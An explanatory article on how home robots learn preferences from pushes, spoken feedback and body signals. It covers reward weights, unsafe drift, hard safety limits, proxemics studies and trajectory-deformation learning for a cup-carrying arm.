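# How home robots learn from preferences and physical corrections, and what keeps that learning safe

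## What home robots adapt and how the adaptation can go wrong

Home robots that fetch and carry things, hand them to people or feed people can adjust how they do these jobs to suit the person they serve. They learn the adjustments from that person, who may push the robot's arm, tell it to slow down, give it a poor rating or lean away. A correction is a person's action that changes what the robot is doing. A preference is how the person wants a task done when there are several ways to do it. Inferring the right preference from a few corrections is hard for any learning system, and a home robot moves its arm close to someone's body while it is still learning.

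Suppose a robot brings a cup of tea to a woman in an armchair. The robot's arm comes in from her left, and when the cup is about thirty centimetres away, she pushes the arm back. The push could mean that the robot should approach from her right, stop further away, move more slowly, loosen its grip so the cup comes free more easily, or avoid crossing in front of her face. Or the robot may not need to change anything, because she does not want tea just now or because she knocked the arm while reaching for her glasses.

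People also touch robots for reasons other than correction. *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a virtual-reality study with a humanoid robot, had separate scenarios for touches to get attention, to correct the arm and to express thanks. Robots also need to react differently to accidental contact. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021), neural networks classify contacts as accidental or intentional, and the robot takes avoiding action after an accident but yields to a deliberate push. Such a system could detect that the woman in the armchair pushed the robot on purpose, but not what she meant by it.

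### Features, weights and the objective

To choose among the possible changes, the robot needs a description of its behaviour in numbers. A feature is a measurable aspect of its motion, such as the height of the cup above the table or the distance from the person. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts when the robot plans. The objective, also called the reward function, is the weighted sum of the features, and the robot looks for the motion that makes this sum as large as possible:

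r = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

Here φ is the list of feature values, θ the list of weights and r the reward. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for an arm that carries a mug of coffee from a cabinet to a table while a person sits nearby. The paper scales every feature to lie between 0 and 1, and it subtracts a penalty for the person's effort so that the robot gains nothing by leaving the person to push it through the task. The robot is given the features but not the true weights, which only the person knows and which differ between people, tasks and even days.

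In an invented example with two features, the feature weights determine whether the robot brings the tea straight across the room or takes a detour. The weight on directness stays at 1.0.

| Path | Directness | Clearance from the person | Reward with clearance weight 0.5 | Reward with clearance weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Detour | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

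The robot goes straight when its clearance weight is below 0.8 and takes the detour when it is above. A robot whose weight is 0.79 therefore changes its route after a tiny update, while a robot at 0.5 can receive several corrections and still go straight. A person watching the arm can't tell how close the weight is to 0.8.

The robot's hypothesis space is the set of all objectives it can consider. In the example, this set contains every pair of weights on directness and clearance. None of these objectives involves approaching from the right, so no amount of pushing could teach the robot that preference.

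### A reaction that ends and a change that lasts

The most common way to handle a push is impedance control, which does not change the weights. The arm behaves like a spring with a damper. It gives way under the hand, resists more the further it is from its planned path, and returns to that path when the person lets go. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) illustrates the shortcoming with a person who grabs a friend's hand to stop the friend spilling a drink. The friend understands the correction, but a robot under impedance control would let the person move its arm and then resume the motion that spills the drink.

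The alternative is to treat the push as evidence about the objective. The robot infers the path the person wanted (the intended trajectory), compares that path's features with those of its own plan, and shifts the weights towards the difference. Then it plans again. The change outlasts the push and affects other movements. Losey and colleagues point out that an arm corrected towards one table will also move closer to a second table. These lasting, wider effects make learning from corrections attractive, but they also make mistakes more serious. If the woman only knocked the arm by accident, an arm that acts like a spring would return to its place, while one that had changed its weights would still be influenced by the knock at breakfast the next day.

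Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, similarly distinguish three ways of fitting a robot to its user. Customisation is a setting the user chooses, such as the robot's voice. Adaptation is a response to the situation, such as turning to face whoever is speaking, and the robot need not retain anything from it. Personalisation builds a lasting model of one individual and keeps updating it, often without any explicit request. They regard the boundaries as loose, and a real robot may do all three in a single interaction. Personalisation lets errors accumulate because its model of the user persists.

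### What each kind of feedback reveals and costs

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback fit one mathematical form. The robot treats whatever the person did as a choice c from a set C of things the person could have done. It translates each option into a robot motion, written ψ(c), and assumes that the person picks options with a probability that rises exponentially with their reward:

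P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all the options c′ in C. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost never errs. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives the probability of each possible set of weights, given what the person did. The formula also covers pressing an off switch. The person could have let the robot carry on, so pressing the switch is evidence that standing still was better than what the robot would have done next.

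The inference depends heavily on the set C, which the robot often has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse, and at home it is easy to guess wrong. For example, the robot might assume that a woman chose not to push with her right arm when she cannot lift it.

A push gives the robot a direction and a size of correction at a definite moment, but it takes physical effort. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and found that greater physical effort was associated with more precise corrections. The participants' average age was under 28. Frail people may not be able to make as much effort, in which case the people who most need a robot would give it the least precise corrections. Pushing also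 requires the arm to be within reach, and the person may be objecting to how close it is.

Speaking takes less effort and lets a person name the feature directly, as in "keep the coffee away from the laptop", but people usually don't say how much. "Further back" could mean ten centimetres or a metre. A robot can also take an instruction too literally. Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water", which a robot could satisfy by not moving at all. To recognise that this is wrong, the robot has to consider what else the person could have said, since someone who wanted it to stay put would have told it to.

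A user can rate a delivery with a tap or a word, but the rating covers the whole delivery, so the robot cannot tell from a low rating whether the speed or the side was wrong. People also rate a robot's performance relative to what they expected, so the same delivery might earn praise in the first week and a complaint in the tenth.

A novice can easily choose between two motions, but must watch both. Each choice gives the robot at most one bit of information, and none about anything the two motions have in common. If both stop thirty centimetres from the chair, the robot learns nothing about how far away the person wants it to stop. In simulated tests by Jeon and colleagues, full demonstrations of a task were the most informative feedback at the start, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

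People give body signals such as gaze, facial expression or leaning away without effort, and may do so unknowingly. A robot can detect from these signals that something is wrong without being able to tell what. Andriella and colleagues note that richer sensing improves personalisation but also exposes more than users mean to disclose, and produces more ambiguous data that the robot could misread.

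### Unsafe drift and its four sources

Unsafe drift occurs when many updates, each apparently requested, gradually take a robot's behaviour outside safe limits. For example, a robot might carry cups at 0.25 metres per second and speed up by 10% whenever someone tells it to hurry. After eight such requests it would move at 0.54 metres per second, more than double its original speed, although nobody asked for an increase that large.

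Unsafe drift differs from "preference drift", the term *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) uses for a change in what the user wants. A robot that misses such a change acts on outdated preferences, but unsafe drift can occur even when the robot follows every request exactly.

Limiting the size of each update does not by itself keep a robot safe. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that keep changing after deployment, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) recommend a cap on how much any single update may change the robot, so that people can notice and reverse a bad one. A cap of ten per cent would have allowed all eight steps in the example. They therefore also require the robot to stay inside an admissible region after every update. They propose measuring failures with a safety-regression rate, the share of update steps at which the robot is outside that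 region.

The most common source of drift is a shortage of corrections. Wang (2026) stresses in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that a correction shows only that the new motion is better than the one it replaced. The woman's push is consistent with an ideal distance of forty centimetres or of two metres. Wang's data set, a large one for this field, has 876 corrections from 120 people, or about seven each. With so little data, a robot relies on assumptions about the average user, and a lesson that works in one setting can fail in another. In a study reported in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections to a simulated arm. A correction could fix the behaviour immediately, but a change in the surroundings could then expose a new fault.

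Each correction is also noisy. Someone who pulls the arm down towards the table may tilt the cup without meaning to, and a robot that learns from every aspect of the pull will then learn to tilt cups. A change in the robot's objective that the person did not mean to cause is called unintended learning. People's decisions about when to correct are unreliable too. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, some participants supervised an arm that would have succeeded in 75 per cent of trials without help, and others supervised one that would have succeeded in 25 per cent. People held back corrections that the less successful arm needed and were more prone to give the more successful arm corrections it did not need, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. The absence of a correction is therefore weak evidence of approval, and errors with a pattern like this one do not average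 out as the robot receives more corrections.

Adaptation can go wrong even when every correction is accurate, because people's preferences can conflict with each other's and one person's can change from day to day. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) formally defines conflict to include both an option that one user prefers and another dislikes, and an option that one user rejects and another does not. If a man with a short reach wants the cup at thirty centimetres and his wife wants the arm a metre away, a robot that averages their preferences stops at sixty-five centimetres, which suits neither of them. A robot that follows the latest correction drifts towards the preferences of whoever corrects it more often. Changes in one person's preferences are also hard to handle. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a humanoid can monitor its surroundings and its own body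 for change, but has no clear signal that the person's preferences have changed.

The last source is a missing concept, which engineers call misspecification, where what the person wants lies outside the robot's hypothesis space. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who pushes an arm down to keep cups close to the table, while the robot has no feature for distance to the table. A standard learner will attribute the push to some feature it does have. Tracking uncertainty does not help, because the calculation only compares the available hypotheses with one another and does not allow for all of them being wrong. They propose estimating how well any hypothesis explains the push and learning less when none does. They concede that a missing concept can still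 be mistaken for slight noise, particularly when the hypothesis space is rich. This matters because a robot can safely keep updating through random noise and let the errors cancel, but if it lacks the right concept it should stop updating while it gathers more evidence, since each further push may change another unrelated weight.

### Wrong forces and hard limits

A robot that misjudges a grip or a distance can hurt someone before she has a chance to correct it, whereas a film service that misjudges her taste just shows her a title she skips, and learns from that. According to Nguyen and colleagues, once a preference sets how much force a robot applies, a wrong preference can affect safety as well as quality.

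GentleHumanoid, one system in their survey, takes a force limit between 5 and 15 newtons as an input. At 5 newtons the robot is gentle enough to hold a balloon, and at 15 it can help a person stand up. The same person may need both settings within an hour. If a robot learned that a woman likes a firm hold while helping her out of a chair, then used the same setting to steady her sore wrist, the force limit would be three times too high. Because the limit is an explicit input, people can at least read it and turn it down without retraining the robot.

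Preferences have to be kept separate from hard limits, which are bounds on force, speed or distance that learning may not change. The robot still maximises the reward θ·φ, but only over motions that stay below a set force and speed and beyond a set distance. Corrections change the weights θ but not the bounds. A heavy penalty in the objective is a poor substitute because enough reward on other features can outweigh it, and the next correction may shrink its weight. Some robots enforce the bounds with a safety filter, which alters a commanded motion as little as possible to keep it within them.

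It makes more sense to decide what users can control by quantity than by product. The user of a home robot arm can choose which side it approaches from, but not its top speed near her head, because an arm that lifts hot tea past someone's face is safety-critical even in a living room. Jeon and colleagues divide by product instead, suggesting that leaving control of the objective to end users might suit home robots, whereas designers of safety-critical systems such as autonomous cars might need to impose constraints in advance.

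Limits also have drawbacks. A force limit of 5 newtons would stop the robot from helping anyone to stand, so someone must set the limits for each task, and some users will want more than those limits allow. Nguyen and colleagues propose that people, not the learning process, control these limits, and that people be able to pause the learning and return the robot to an earlier state known to be good. If the woman tells the robot to hurry when it is already at its speed limit, it should keep its speed and tell her why.

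## Learning approach side, distance and speed from people's reactions

When a person leans away, a robot can find out what bothered them by making small changes to its behaviour and comparing the person's reactions. In 2008 Mitsunaga and colleagues published an early version of this idea, in which a humanoid robot adjusted its distance from the person, how much it met their gaze, and the speed and timing of its movements. Nobody had to push the robot or answer questions, because it relied on two body signals. It took more movement by the person as a sign of discomfort and more time looking at its face as a sign of comfort.

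The robot learned by policy gradient reinforcement learning. A policy is the rule a robot acts on, in this case its list of settings, and the gradient is the direction in which changing the settings would raise the score fastest. The robot has no formula for a person's comfort, so it estimates the gradient by experiment:

1. The robot starts from its current settings, for example a distance of 60 centimetres and a moderate speed.
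2. It draws up a batch of variations. In each one, every setting goes up by a small amount ε, goes down by ε or stays the same, at random.
3. It behaves according to each variation in turn and scores the person's reaction.
4. For each setting, it averages the scores of the variations that raised it (S⁺), left it alone (S⁰) and lowered it (S⁻).
5. If S⁰ is the highest, the setting stays where it is. Otherwise the robot moves it towards the better side.
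6. The robot repeats the process from the new settings.

The update for setting number j is:

xⱼ ← xⱼ + η·εⱼ·Aⱼ / |A|

Here Aⱼ is S⁺ − S⁻, or zero if leaving the setting alone scored best. |A| is the size of the differences across all the settings, and η sets the length of the step. Dividing by |A| stops one strong reaction from causing a huge jump. But it also makes the step just as long when the differences are tiny, so a robot serving a contented person can keep changing its settings in response to random variation.

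Varying every setting at once saves time because each trial gives information about all of them, but learning is still slow. If a batch has ten trials of half a minute each, the robot can update its settings six times in half an hour of continuous interaction. A household robot that approaches someone ten times a day would need six days for the same six updates, and during those days the person may be tired, ill or in a hurry. Only three or four trials in each batch would test a larger distance, and those would also differ in speed and gaze. If the person glanced at the clock during one of them, the robot might adjust its distance in the wrong direction.

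Mitsunaga and colleagues tested their method with twelve people. It did not work for everyone, and only some of the learned settings came close to the preferences that participants stated. *Adapting approaching proxemics of a service robot based on physical user behavior* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method was also limited because the robot learned one distance for each type of interaction, such as intimate or social, and kept to it whatever the person was doing.

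### Which side to approach from

The classic experiments on the side of approach, which Mitsunaga and colleagues did not include among their settings, come from the University of Hertfordshire. In *How May I Serve You?*, Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues (2006) asked people to imagine that they had come home tired, sat down in an armchair and sent a robot for the television remote. The robot brought it from the front, left and right, in varying order. The researchers ran the experiment with 38 volunteers at a conference and then with 15 more under laboratory conditions.

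The researchers had expected people to prefer a frontal approach, which would let them watch the robot the whole time, but 80 per cent liked it least. Over both trials, 59 per cent preferred the right, 28 per cent the left and 13 per cent the front. On a comfort scale from 1 to 5, the right scored 4.15, the left 3.76 and the front 2.43. Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues later confirmed in a larger trial, reported in *Robotic etiquette*, that most seated people dislike a frontal approach.

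Approaching from the right is therefore a reasonable default, but it is wrong for about four people in ten. Handedness did not predict which side people preferred, though with only three left-handed participants the experiment could hardly have detected an effect. Men disliked being approached from the front more often than women did (90 against 67 per cent).

Learning the approach side in small steps is harder than learning the distance. Most people like an approach from the front less than one from either side, so a robot that starts on the left and shifts its angle a few degrees at a time will get worse reactions with each step towards the front. It will stay on the left even if the person would much prefer the right, unless it tries the right side or asks.

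How close people want a robot to stop also depends on the direction it comes from. In the laboratory trial, 8 of the 15 participants said the robot stopped too close when it came from the front. Nobody said this when it came from the left or right, and 6 of the 15 thought it stopped too far away when it came from the right. If a frontal approach makes a seated person uncomfortable, the robot may therefore need to approach from the side instead of stopping farther away.

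Some participants complained that the robot stopped too far in front of them, usually because their legs were stretched out and its safety mechanism stopped it at their feet. If a robot learned from these complaints to always stop closer, it would come too close the next time the person sat upright.

### Speed and reach

None of the 15 laboratory participants thought the robot approached too fast, and 40 per cent thought it too slow, but it was travelling at only about 0.25 to 0.4 metres per second. A more recent paper, *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), cites experiments in which people wanted more room and felt less comfortable as the robot's speed rose. So if a robot learns a comfortable distance at low speed and then learns to move faster, it needs to relearn the distance.

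A robot's arm position also affects how close people let it come. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked straight towards each of 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second. Participants pressed a button to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, from hanging down to stretched out 45 centimetres in front of its body. People stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres further away when its arms were fully stretched than when they were down.

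Those distances are measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair. Since the arms reached 45 centimetres forward, people let the hands come 9 to 14 centimetres closer than they had let the body come. The point at which a person stops a robot is therefore a poor measure of the physical gap between them, and a robot that learned only from the button could end up with its hands nearer than its designers intended.

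Gao and colleagues turned the results into planning boundaries. With its arms down, the robot could come as close as 0.88 metres before more than a fifth of the participants would have stopped it. With its arms stretched out, the boundary was 1.47 metres. In a calculated example, a robot that needed to reach 1.10 metres stopped at 1.47, lowered its arms and continued. This would not help a robot that has to keep its arms out to carry a cup of tea, and the researchers did not test how people react to the arms moving. They treat physical safety as a separate limit that the robot has to meet before the boundaries based on people's reactions apply.

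A robot can make people uncomfortable by keeping too far away as well as by coming too close. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested seven sizes of space around people with a robot that accompanied ten of them as they walked. They worried about collisions when the space was small and about the robot losing them when it was large. In *Look Further* (2026), a pilot study for a delivery robot in residential buildings, ten people watched a robot move aside for them in a corridor. They found it uncomfortably close when it reacted at 6 metres, but some found it confusing when it reacted at 10 metres, and the developers chose 8 metres.

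### Getting used to the robot

A preference measured on the first day may not last. In *Living with Robots*, Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007) measured how close 33 people wanted a robot to come in a furnished house. Participants pressed a button when the robot was close enough. Twelve of them took part in eight one-hour sessions over five weeks. Their average distance was 565 millimetres in the first week, 570 in the second and 514 in the fifth. The change narrowly missed statistical significance, but the sample was small.

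Preferences about direction also faded. In the first week, the full group let the robot come closer from a front corner than from straight ahead. By the fifth week, the 12 regular participants let it come slightly closer from straight ahead. A robot that learned to avoid the front in the first week might be taking an unnecessary detour a month later.

These results support continued learning, and the authors call for robots that change their social rules over time. But people in the same room may not be equally familiar with the robot. Suppose a robot has learned to stop 51 centimetres from a man who has lived with it for a month. His sister, who has never met the robot, visits and sits in the same chair. She may want the extra five centimetres that he wanted at first, or much more. A grandchild may need a different distance, but the study did not test children. Its 12 participants were aged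 21 to 40.

The robot should store what it learns under the person's name and return to a cautious default with anyone it does not recognise. If several people are in the room, it has to handle their conflicting preferences. It also needs a hard limit on how close it gets to people, because even an accurate record of one person's comfort does not help it predict how suddenly a child might reach out.

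The task affects how close people let a robot come as much as time does. In the first week, people let the robot come within 489 millimetres when they had to examine cups on its tray, but wanted about 600 millimetres when it was only passing through or taking voice commands. A robot that learned mainly while handing things over would therefore pass people more than ten centimetres too close.

People still cared about controlling the robot after they got used to it. In half of the approaches, the button stopped the robot or made it turn away. In the others, it only recorded the distance, and the robot kept coming until it was 12 centimetres away. By the fifth week, five of the 12 participants named the task with the cups as the most comfortable when the button controlled the robot, but only one did when it just recorded the distance. Koay and colleagues interpret this as a growing wish to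 be able to step in. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to keep the stop button even after the robot has learned a person's habits.

There is little evidence over longer periods. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people using a navigation robot through three sessions in three weeks. It notes that very few researchers have studied assistive robots over time and that short trials may misrepresent how people eventually use them. Gao and colleagues leave habituation to future work.

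### Asking instead of watching

A robot has to guess much less when people can tell it what was wrong. Samarakoon and colleagues built one that learns its stopping distance from the phrases "too close" and "too far". Before approaching, it watches the person through a depth camera for ten seconds and measures how far their limbs extend and how fast they move, so it gives someone exercising more space than someone reading. It blends five overlapping distance categories, whose centres start at 15, 45, 90, 135 and 165 centimetres.

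The robot takes either phrase to mean an error of 33 per cent of the current distance. It then shifts the centre a of each category:

a ← a + 0.5·e·μ

Here e is the assumed error, positive for "too close" and negative for "too far", and μ is how strongly that category contributed to the distance. In one session the robot stopped 55 centimetres from a participant who was reading, and the participant said "too far". The robot assumed an error of 18 centimetres and reduced one category's distance from 45 centimetres to 39 and another's from 90 to 87, so a remark about reading also slightly changed how close the robot would come during other activities.

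Eighteen people each received 20 approaches from the learning robot and 20 from a version that could not learn, without knowing which was which. The researchers measured satisfaction as the share of the last ten approaches that a person had called "ok". For the learning robot, it rose from 0.39 after ten approaches to 0.71 after twenty, while the other version showed no comparable improvement. The difference was significant from the fourteenth approach on. This is good evidence that a few words can quickly improve a stopping distance, though people were still dissatisfied with nearly three in ten of the last ten approaches.

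The same participant's record shows why the remaining errors are hard to remove. On the sixth approach, the robot stopped 32 centimetres away while the participant was reading, and the participant said "too close". On the eleventh, the participant was reading again and said "too close" at 56 centimetres, despite having called 55 centimetres "too far" at the start. The participant's limbs were more spread out by then, which may partly explain the reversal. On both approaches, the robot got this feedback only after it had come too close.

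Samarakoon and colleagues limit how far each category can move and note that designers could set the ranges to prevent dangerous approaches. In the experiment, however, the limits mainly kept the categories in order, and the lower limit for the nearest category was zero, so they would not have guaranteed any particular distance between the robot and the person.

The robot also counts silence as "ok". Participants were told to comment on every approach, so the experiment did not test this rule. At home, a person might say nothing because she is asleep, on the phone, unable to speak or afraid. Counting her silence as approval would not change the settings directly, but it would make a bad distance look good.

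### When stillness means fear

The same problem is more serious with body signals. Mitsunaga and colleagues scored movement as discomfort and looking at the robot's face as comfort, but a frightened person may freeze and stare. In the invented example below, the score is the percentage of time the person looks at the robot's face minus the number of centimetres they move.

| Stopping distance | Person who backs away | Person who freezes |
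|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 40 − 30 = 10 | 90 − 0 = 90 |
| 60 cm | 50 − 15 = 35 | 80 − 5 = 75 |
| 70 cm | 50 − 5 = 45 | 60 − 10 = 50 |

A robot that starts at 60 centimetres correctly moves away from the person who backs off, but it moves closer to the person who freezes. If that frightens her more, she moves even less and watches the robot even harder, which raises the score and brings the robot closer again. More data would not correct this, because the score counts stillness and watching as signs of comfort even when fear causes them. Someone who cannot easily move away, because of frailty or a low chair, could produce the same pattern.

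People can become more uncomfortable without visibly reacting. Gao and colleagues ran their experiment in a room 5 metres wide and in another half as wide. The width had no detectable effect on where people stopped the robot, but in the narrow room they gave lower comfort ratings, their pupils were wider, and 36 of the 41 said they felt more constrained by the robot. The researchers note that people outside a laboratory might step back, turn aside, speak or show no visible response.

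Richer sensors have not solved the problem so far. Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *SensHRPS*, fitted 19 people with eye-tracking glasses while they chatted with Ameca, a humanoid robot 1.87 metres tall, at distances from 2 metres down to 0.5. The best model classified people as comfortable or uncomfortable with 67 per cent accuracy. It recognised comfort better than discomfort, though a robot deciding whether to come closer has more need to detect discomfort. Everyone started at 2 metres and moved closer in steps, so the effect of distance is mixed up with the effect of getting used to the robot.

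Facial expressions are also an unreliable guide to fear. In *Towards Adaptive Assistance*, Sharma, Marshall and colleagues (2025) tested an emotion recogniser on a home-assistance robot by asking four people to make faces in front of its camera. It identified 457 of 460 samples of anger but only 66 of 476 samples of fear, and labelled most of the other fear samples as anger or sadness. Of the 68 samples it labelled as fear, 66 were correct. A robot could reasonably back away whenever such a system detects fear, but it should not treat a failure to detect fear as a reason to come closer. The expressions were posed, which probably made them easier to recognise than the face of someone trying to hide alarm.

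Some researchers now use brain signals. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used the brain's electrical response when a person notices an error. Recordings from 12 people helped train a simulated arm to move household objects while avoiding obstacles. This response is closer than fidgeting to a judgement of the robot's action, but measuring it requires a sensor on the head. A current project at the University of Southampton instead combines explicit feedback with facial expression, posture and speech, and constrains the robot's decisions. Combining signals helps most when they disagree. For example, if a person says "fine" while leaning away, the robot has a reason to stop and ask.

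### Trials that come too close

Even a robot that reads every reaction correctly has to try distances the person may dislike. Suppose it has found the right distance, 60 centimetres, and continues to vary it by 10. It will stop at 50 on about a third of its approaches. It needs those trials to notice when preferences change, but to the person it seems to keep coming too close for no reason.

Simulation is a good place to rule out plainly wrong settings because a bad trial there hurts nobody, but it cannot show how a particular person will feel when a real arm approaches her. At home, the robot can make smaller variations as it learns, and it can avoid experimenting while it carries something hot or the person is asleep. A minimum distance keeps the trials from becoming dangerous, but a person may still find 50 centimetres too close, even if it is well above that minimum.

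A more cautious robot would back away at any sign of discomfort, even an ambiguous one, and come closer only when asked. It would learn more slowly and sometimes stop too far away, so a person with a short reach would have to call it nearer. But someone who had frozen in her chair would not have to say anything to keep it from coming closer.

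## Learning from a push: the robot arm that carries a cup

When a person pushes a robot's arm, she shows it both that something is wrong and which way to move. If she only leans away, the robot has to find out by trial what bothered her. Losey and colleagues developed a method that uses the direction of the push to change the robot's objective during the task. They introduced it in 2017, adapted it to clumsy pushes in 2018 and published the full account in 2021.

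In one example, the arm holds the mug so high on its way to the table that the mug would break if it slipped. When the person sitting beside it pushes the arm down, the robot should give more weight to staying low and carry the mug lower for the rest of the trip.

### From a force to an intended trajectory

The arm senses only the torque that the person's hand adds at its joints at one moment. To find out what the push implies for height or clearance, the robot first turns it into a whole path that the person might have preferred:

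ξₕ = ξᵣ + μA⁻¹Uₕ

Here ξᵣ is the robot's planned path, stored as a list of waypoints, and ξₕ is the intended trajectory. Uₕ contains the person's push at the current waypoint and zeros elsewhere. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the push over the neighbouring waypoints, and μ sets how far the path bends for a given push.

In the invented example below, a path has five waypoints, all 40 centimetres above the table. The person pushes the arm down at the middle waypoint, lowering that waypoint by 10 centimetres.

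| Height in cm | Start | Second | Middle | Fourth | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Push not spread | 40 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Push spread by A⁻¹ | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 40 |

Without the spreading, the arm would dip for an instant and come straight back up, which isn't what someone pushing a mug towards a table wants. Losey and colleagues used a matrix in their experiments that penalises changes in velocity between one waypoint and the next, so the bend is gradual. The first version of the work, from 2017, penalised changes in acceleration instead. The real arm bends a list of joint angles rather than heights, but the principle is the same.

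The start and goal are fixed, so a push can change how the mug travels but not where it ends up. The woman in the armchair could not use a push to teach this arm to stop further from her. She could not teach it to slow down either, because the method changes the path's shape but not its timing. Losey and colleagues say that preferences about timing would need a different way of inferring the intended trajectory.

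The bending step comes from *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017), which used it without any learning. Ten people held the handle of a robotic wrist exoskeleton and guided a cursor around a circle, past two obstacles that the robot had no information about. When the planned path bent in response to their pushes, they applied less than half as much torque as with impedance control alone, and pushed for 21 per cent of the time instead of 58. They spent slightly more time touching the obstacles (1.4 per cent against 0.7), but the difference was not statistically significant.

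Choosing μ is harder in a home than in a laboratory. With a large μ, even a light push bends the path a long way, which suits someone with little strength but also makes the arm more sensitive to accidental knocks. Losey and O'Malley recommend filtering the measured force, for example by ignoring anything below a threshold. This will screen out a sleeve brushing the arm, but not an elbow that hits it hard. Losey and O'Malley also suggest checking each bent path against the arm's joint limits and known obstacles, and keeping the previous path if the new one fails.

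### From the intended trajectory to new weights

The robot now has two paths to compare. It adds up each feature along both of them, writes the totals as Φ(ξₕ) and Φ(ξᵣ), and moves the weights by the difference:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

A feature's weight goes up if the intended trajectory scores higher on that feature than the planned path, and down if it scores lower. The learning rate α sets the size of the change.

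Losey and colleagues derive this rule from the same kind of model of the person as Jeon and colleagues use, with an added penalty for distance from the planned path, since bending the path further takes more effort:

P(ξₕ | ξᵣ, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξₕ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²)

They also assume that the person's true weights probably lie near the robot's initial weights θ⁰, with a variance of α. After an approximation that avoids adding up over every possible path, the most probable weights are those that maximise

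Σ θ·(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)) − ‖θ − θ⁰‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over all the pushes so far. The first part favours weights under which the intended trajectories beat the planned ones, and the second part holds the weights near their starting values. Setting the slope to zero gives θ = θ⁰ + αΣ(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)), which is what the robot gets by applying the update once per push. The effort penalty drops out because it does not depend on the weights.

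The derivation shows that a small α suits a robot whose factory settings are good, and a large α suits one that starts from a rough guess. It also shows that the effects of pushes add up, and that the thirtieth push changes the weights by the same rule as the first. Nothing in the formula stops a weight from growing or shrinking indefinitely, so whether the learning is stable is a separate question.

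How much the robot learns depends on how hard and how long a person pushes, as well as on the change they want. A push twice as hard bends the path twice as far and so changes the weights about twice as much. The robot also updates at every timestep while the hand is on the arm, so a long push counts for more than a short one. If a strong man and his frail wife want the same change, the robot will learn it faster from him.

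Losey and colleagues point out that their update matches rules from two earlier lines of research, in which a robot learned from a correction or a demonstration and improved the next time it performed the task. Their arm, which follows its plan under impedance control, instead updates the weights and replans at every timestep of a push, so it changes the rest of its current movement.

A robot that learns from a push replans its path instead of only bending the existing one. In a simulation, a person wanted the robot to carry coffee around a laptop instead of over it. After four corrections, the learning robot avoided the laptop by itself. A robot that adopted each bent path without changing its weights made only local changes, and the simulated person had to correct it more often and with more effort.

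Losey and colleagues replan the whole path from the start, although planning only from the arm's current position to the goal would save time. If the plan always began wherever the person had pushed the arm, the arm would never resist her. The resistance helps her judge where the robot is heading and whether she needs to push again.

### The shortcuts that make it fast enough

Ideally, the robot would keep a probability for every possible set of weights and choose each movement both for how well it does the task and for what it might reveal about the person. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which something important, here the person's weights, stays hidden. An arm with seven joints has fourteen numbers to track, a position and a speed for each joint, plus one hidden weight for each feature. Losey and colleagues note that recent solvers could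 not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with four numbers, and their arm needs an answer within milliseconds to seconds.

The method therefore simplifies the problem in several ways. The robot plans as if it will learn the true weights at the next moment, so it never acts just to find out more, such as by pausing beside the laptop to see whether the person objects. It also plans a single path and follows it, instead of working out the best action for every position it might end up in.

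The shortcut that matters most for safety is that the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights. The planner therefore treats an estimate based on one ambiguous push the same as one based on fifty clear pushes. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) describe a person who pushes a cup of coffee away from a laptop that stands near a table. The robot learns to avoid both the laptop and the table, although the person may have wanted it to cross the table. With only a best estimate, it cannot represent that it has good evidence about the laptop and hardly any about the table.

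Their alternative uses a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, to estimate the weights and how uncertain each one is. The robot then adjusts the more uncertain weights in larger steps, and it can plan cautiously when nobody is there to correct it. It plans for the least favourable of several sets of weights: its best estimate, and versions with each weight shifted up or down by one standard deviation. With two features, that makes five sets. In the example, the robot stays away from the table until the uncertainty falls. A home robot could likewise give people more room while its estimate of how much they want is uncertain.

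The filter learned faster than the ordinary update across 48 simulated arrangements of the start position, laptop and table, even though bias in the simulated person's corrections violated the filter's assumptions. Losey and O'Malley did not test the filter with real people.

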